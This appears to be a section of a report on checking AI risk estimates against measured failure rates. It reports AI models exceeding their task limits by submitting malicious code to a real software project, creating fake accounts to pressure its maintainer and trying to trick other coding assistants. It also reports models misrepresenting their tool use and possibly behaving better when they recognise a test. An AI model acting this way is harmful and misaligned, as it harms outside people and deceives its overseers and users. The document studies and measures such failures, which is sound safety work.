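For failures that a developer can provoke or observe in its own systems, it can measure the rate and compare it with the judge's estimate. Often the measurement finds no failures at all. The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If failures are independent and each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

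*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A record of 30,000 runs without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, such a record would occur less than one time in twenty. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to work out which failures are likely to appear in 100,000 sampled conversations. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

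The rule makes it easier to refute a judge's estimate than to confirm it. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 30 failures in 30,000 runs, so if there were none, a judge that gave that estimate was wrong about those runs. But 30,000 clean runs are compatible with estimates of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To support a rate below 1 in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean runs.

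This all assumes that the grader would have noticed any failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit after 30,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 1 in 5,000. Developers can plant known cases to estimate how many failures a grader misses. Anthropic's widened search for break-ins found all four incidents the company already knew about. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty.

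The runs also have to resemble the use the judge is meant to assess. A rate pooled across several models can fail to describe any of them. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (8%) of the hacking test that went wrong in July 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). If both organisations counted in the same way, the other models did so in only 1 of their 79 runs (1.3%). A judge given only the 8% figure would greatly underestimate the risk for Mythos 5 and greatly overestimate it for the other models.

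### Rates from ordinary conversations

The failure rate on prompts written to provoke failures may be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI start from real ChatGPT conversations instead. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misconduct, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same graders count the same kinds of misconduct in real traffic, so the forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong.

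The researchers looked at three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts was right in 7 (54%).

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their numerical forecasts before they saw the outcomes, though after the model's release. They compared these forecasts with a much simpler one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Overall, the simulation was no better. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, winning 8 of the 11 in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and only 3 of the 9 in which it changed less. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies show why:

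| Misconduct | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent content | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation underestimated it by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment. They estimate that if the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

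An AI risk judge should have to beat the same simple forecast, the last measured rate. If its estimates are no closer to the outcomes than that rate, the news it reads is not improving them. The comparison must also be fair. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues discovered that they had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 268, which made their own method look better. They also found a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompts comparison. After the corrections, the simulation beat that comparison in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8. Anyone who keeps a forecast log should check and freeze the comparison figures along with the forecasts.

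Outsiders can't use private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates were usually within about a factor of three of the real ones. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. Outside researchers can therefore check a judge's estimates much better for chatbots than for agents, which caused the incidents of 2026.

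Even with private data, a simulation will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A clean record contains more information than the rule of three uses. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked a thousand times, and some requests come much closer to succeeding than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate to the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

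The method relies on a pattern in how often the worst query in *n* succeeds. If that probability is written as 10 to the power −*x*, *x* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, the one-in-100 query might succeed with a probability of 1 in 10,000 (*x* = 4) and the one-in-1,000 query with a probability of 1 in 100 (*x* = 2), so *x* has halved. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed 10% of the time (*x* = 1) and the worst in 100,000 will succeed 32% of the time (*x* = 0.5). If the test had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, it would probably have found no successes.

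Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method made them in 34% of those forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

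*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* turns such estimates into a probability for a whole period of use. 

The 2026 paper starts with the share of queries whose risk exceeds a given level. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the next 10,000 queries exceeds the level is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

Both methods can provide a figure to compare with a judge's estimate before any incident has happened. They assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt and users find new applications. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for query volumes up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries.

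### Replaying an incident

After a serious incident, a judge has a lot of text about one case. Replaying the incident can show whether what happened was rare. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a replay of AISI's own incident. During the hacking test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

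The researchers summarized Mythos 5's history up to the attack, edited the summary, and let the model continue from it in a simulation without internet access. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

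A judge that estimated risk by interviewing the models in this part of the study would have been badly wrong. Six of the seven frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

These rates start from the moment before an attack, so they don't measure how often a model reaches that point. To test models more broadly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

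| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The July attack was clearly not a one-off for Mythos 5, so a judge was right to raise its estimate sharply for that model. Raising the estimate equally for all eight models would have been an overreaction for several of them, at least in these conditions. Models with a measured rate of zero might still attack occasionally. A rate of 0.3% implies roughly 300 runs or more per model, and no failures in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, or more if runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. GPT-5.5 also held back mainly because of practical obstacles, according to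 its written reasoning, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

### When a model recognises the test

All these rates depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 30,000 test runs and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 3,000 runs are informative about real use, so a clean record supports a rate below 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. The tester usually doesn't know what share of runs the model recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

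In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models were much more aware that they were being tested, and the attack rate fell from 60% to 0.3%. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models were better aligned or just better at spotting the test. A judge that assumed the fall reflected better alignment might underestimate the risk.

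Awareness can also raise a measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way. The size of either error is unknown, so these rates need a wider uncertainty range than the number of runs alone would give.

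Tests built from real conversations suffer much less from this problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Agents are harder to simulate realistically because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. When the researchers gave the simulator the right version of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to services, a model could tell simulated work from real work no better than chance. Without any of these aids, the model mistook simulated work for real work only 12% of the time.

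### Auditing changes of threshold

To find out whether recent incidents sway safety thresholds, an auditor has to examine the decisions that set them. A developer may overreact to news even if its judge is perfectly calibrated, or it may ignore a judge that overreacts. For each threshold, the developer first writes down what evidence would tighten or relax it, how large a loss it assumes, how much expected harm it accepts, and when it will review the threshold. Whenever it changes a threshold, it updates this record and adds the judge's estimates from before and after the event that prompted the change.

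Suppose a developer had six publicised incidents in two years and changed its safety thresholds twelve times. The 30 days after each incident add up to about a quarter of the period, so about three changes should fall in them by chance. If an auditor finds eight, which would happen by chance about once in 400 times, incidents evidently prompt changes. But those changes aren't necessarily overreactions, because an incident also provides evidence about the risk.

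The written reasons help to separate the cases. In this example, five of the eight changes match a trigger that the developer had set beforehand. For two others, the board recorded that it now accepts less risk, and the risk estimate did not change. For the last, the judge doubled its probability although the incident added almost nothing to a long record, so this change is the best candidate for overweighting. The auditor should look just as hard for triggers that were met but led to no change because nobody outside had noticed, and for emergency measures that nobody reviewed after the emergency ended.

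People can write reasons to fit a decision they have already made, so the dates on the records matter. The auditor can also remove the names, dates and press coverage from a file and ask independent experts whether the evidence would justify the change. An audit of only a dozen decisions can find suspicious cases but can't establish a reliable error rate. Outsiders can't do this audit unless the developer publishes the triggers and figures.

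### What corrections achieve

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about events such as elections and share prices. Asking the models to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, from a little over 0.2. Asking them to reason in frequencies improved it by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested.

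Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030. This was one of only two significant effects, both harmful. The prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, which were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. The models may have sounded more rigorous without having better evidence. Current models may react differently, but a developer has no reason to assume that adding "consider the base rate" to a prompt solves the problem, and the judge also needs a base rate to work from.

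Averaging several estimates can cancel random errors, but estimates given in a single answer are not independent. Taking the median over separate articles helped the small forecaster that Lu and Zhang tested. In Jhang's example, a model put the chance that a birdwatcher was also a lorry driver at 2% when asked directly, and its five weighted estimates averaged 1.925%. In problems with a known right answer, asking for a weight with each estimate increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. The request itself caused the increase, since using the weights rather than ignoring them made a difference of only about 0.05 points.

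The same study supports written-out arithmetic. Its problems resemble the position of someone who receives an alarm. Suppose 1% of runs involve misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the innocent ones. In 10,000 runs it will flag 90 guilty and 990 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged run is guilty is

90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%.

When the models wrote out a short calculation of this kind, their error was close to the lowest possible, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for coin tosses. But Jhang warns that context can still bias a model with nearly perfect arithmetic, so a judge that calculates well should take the insertion test anyway.

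The benefit can also disappear when a judge turns its number into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe predictions with phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", keeping the predictions the same but changing the subject between floods, cancer, gambling and restaurants. Giving the models ready-made statistics made their wording depend less on the subject, but the wording still didn't reliably match the numbers, particularly when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Most of the models were small. A developer can avoid the problem by passing on the number instead of a phrase.

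Once a forecast log contains hundreds of outcomes, the developer can also correct the judge's figures directly. In the invented log, forecasts made soon after incidents averaged 12% when the correct figure was 5%. Multiplying the odds by 0.39 corrects this, and would turn a later forecast of 30% into 14%. The developer has to collect new outcomes whenever it replaces the model behind the judge. Supplying counts and exposure in the briefing is the better first step because it needs no outcomes.

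### A risk score that outcomes keep in check

Computer security already has a risk score with regular feedback. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a new score every day for each flaw in the main public catalogue, and companies use the scores to decide which flaws to repair first. Security firms and other partners report the attacks they detect, so anyone with those reports can check the scores a month later. If the scores are calibrated, attackers should have tried to exploit about 200 of every 10,000 flaws that scored about 2%.

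FIRST published one such comparison for October 2023. Attackers targeted about 3,900 of roughly 139,000 flaws within 30 days. A company that repaired every flaw with a high severity rating would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws, but only by repairing 57% of all flaws. If it had repaired only flaws with an EPSS score of at least 10%, it would have covered 63% of the attacked flaws by repairing less than 3% of all flaws. The comparison shows that the score separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones. It doesn't test calibration, which requires repeating the check on the 2% group at every score level.

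The 2023 version of EPSS used more than a thousand features, including published attack code and mentions on social media. A statistical model weighted each feature by how well it had predicted real attacks, so discussion of a flaw raises its score only to the extent that discussion has helped predict attacks in the past. An AI risk judge with data on enough outcomes could treat news of incidents in the same way.

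The feedback for EPSS counts an attack that no partner detects as no attack, so EPSS is at best calibrated to detected attacks. EPSS also doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do.

EPSS forecasts can be checked against thousands of outcomes a month, but a catastrophe of the kind OpenAI's framework describes has never happened, and people are working to prevent one. If one judge puts the risk at 0.1% a year and another at 1%, their Brier scores after a century without a catastrophe would be 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect even though the estimates differ tenfold.

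Developers can check a judge's estimates for smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as escapes from a sandbox or single steps of an attack. Good calibration on these events is some reassurance, but a judge that is right about frequent failures can still misjudge how often they combine into a catastrophe. By the rule of three, even thirty developers going ten years without a catastrophe would only support a rate below 1% per developer per year, and by then they would have long since replaced the models the judge assessed.
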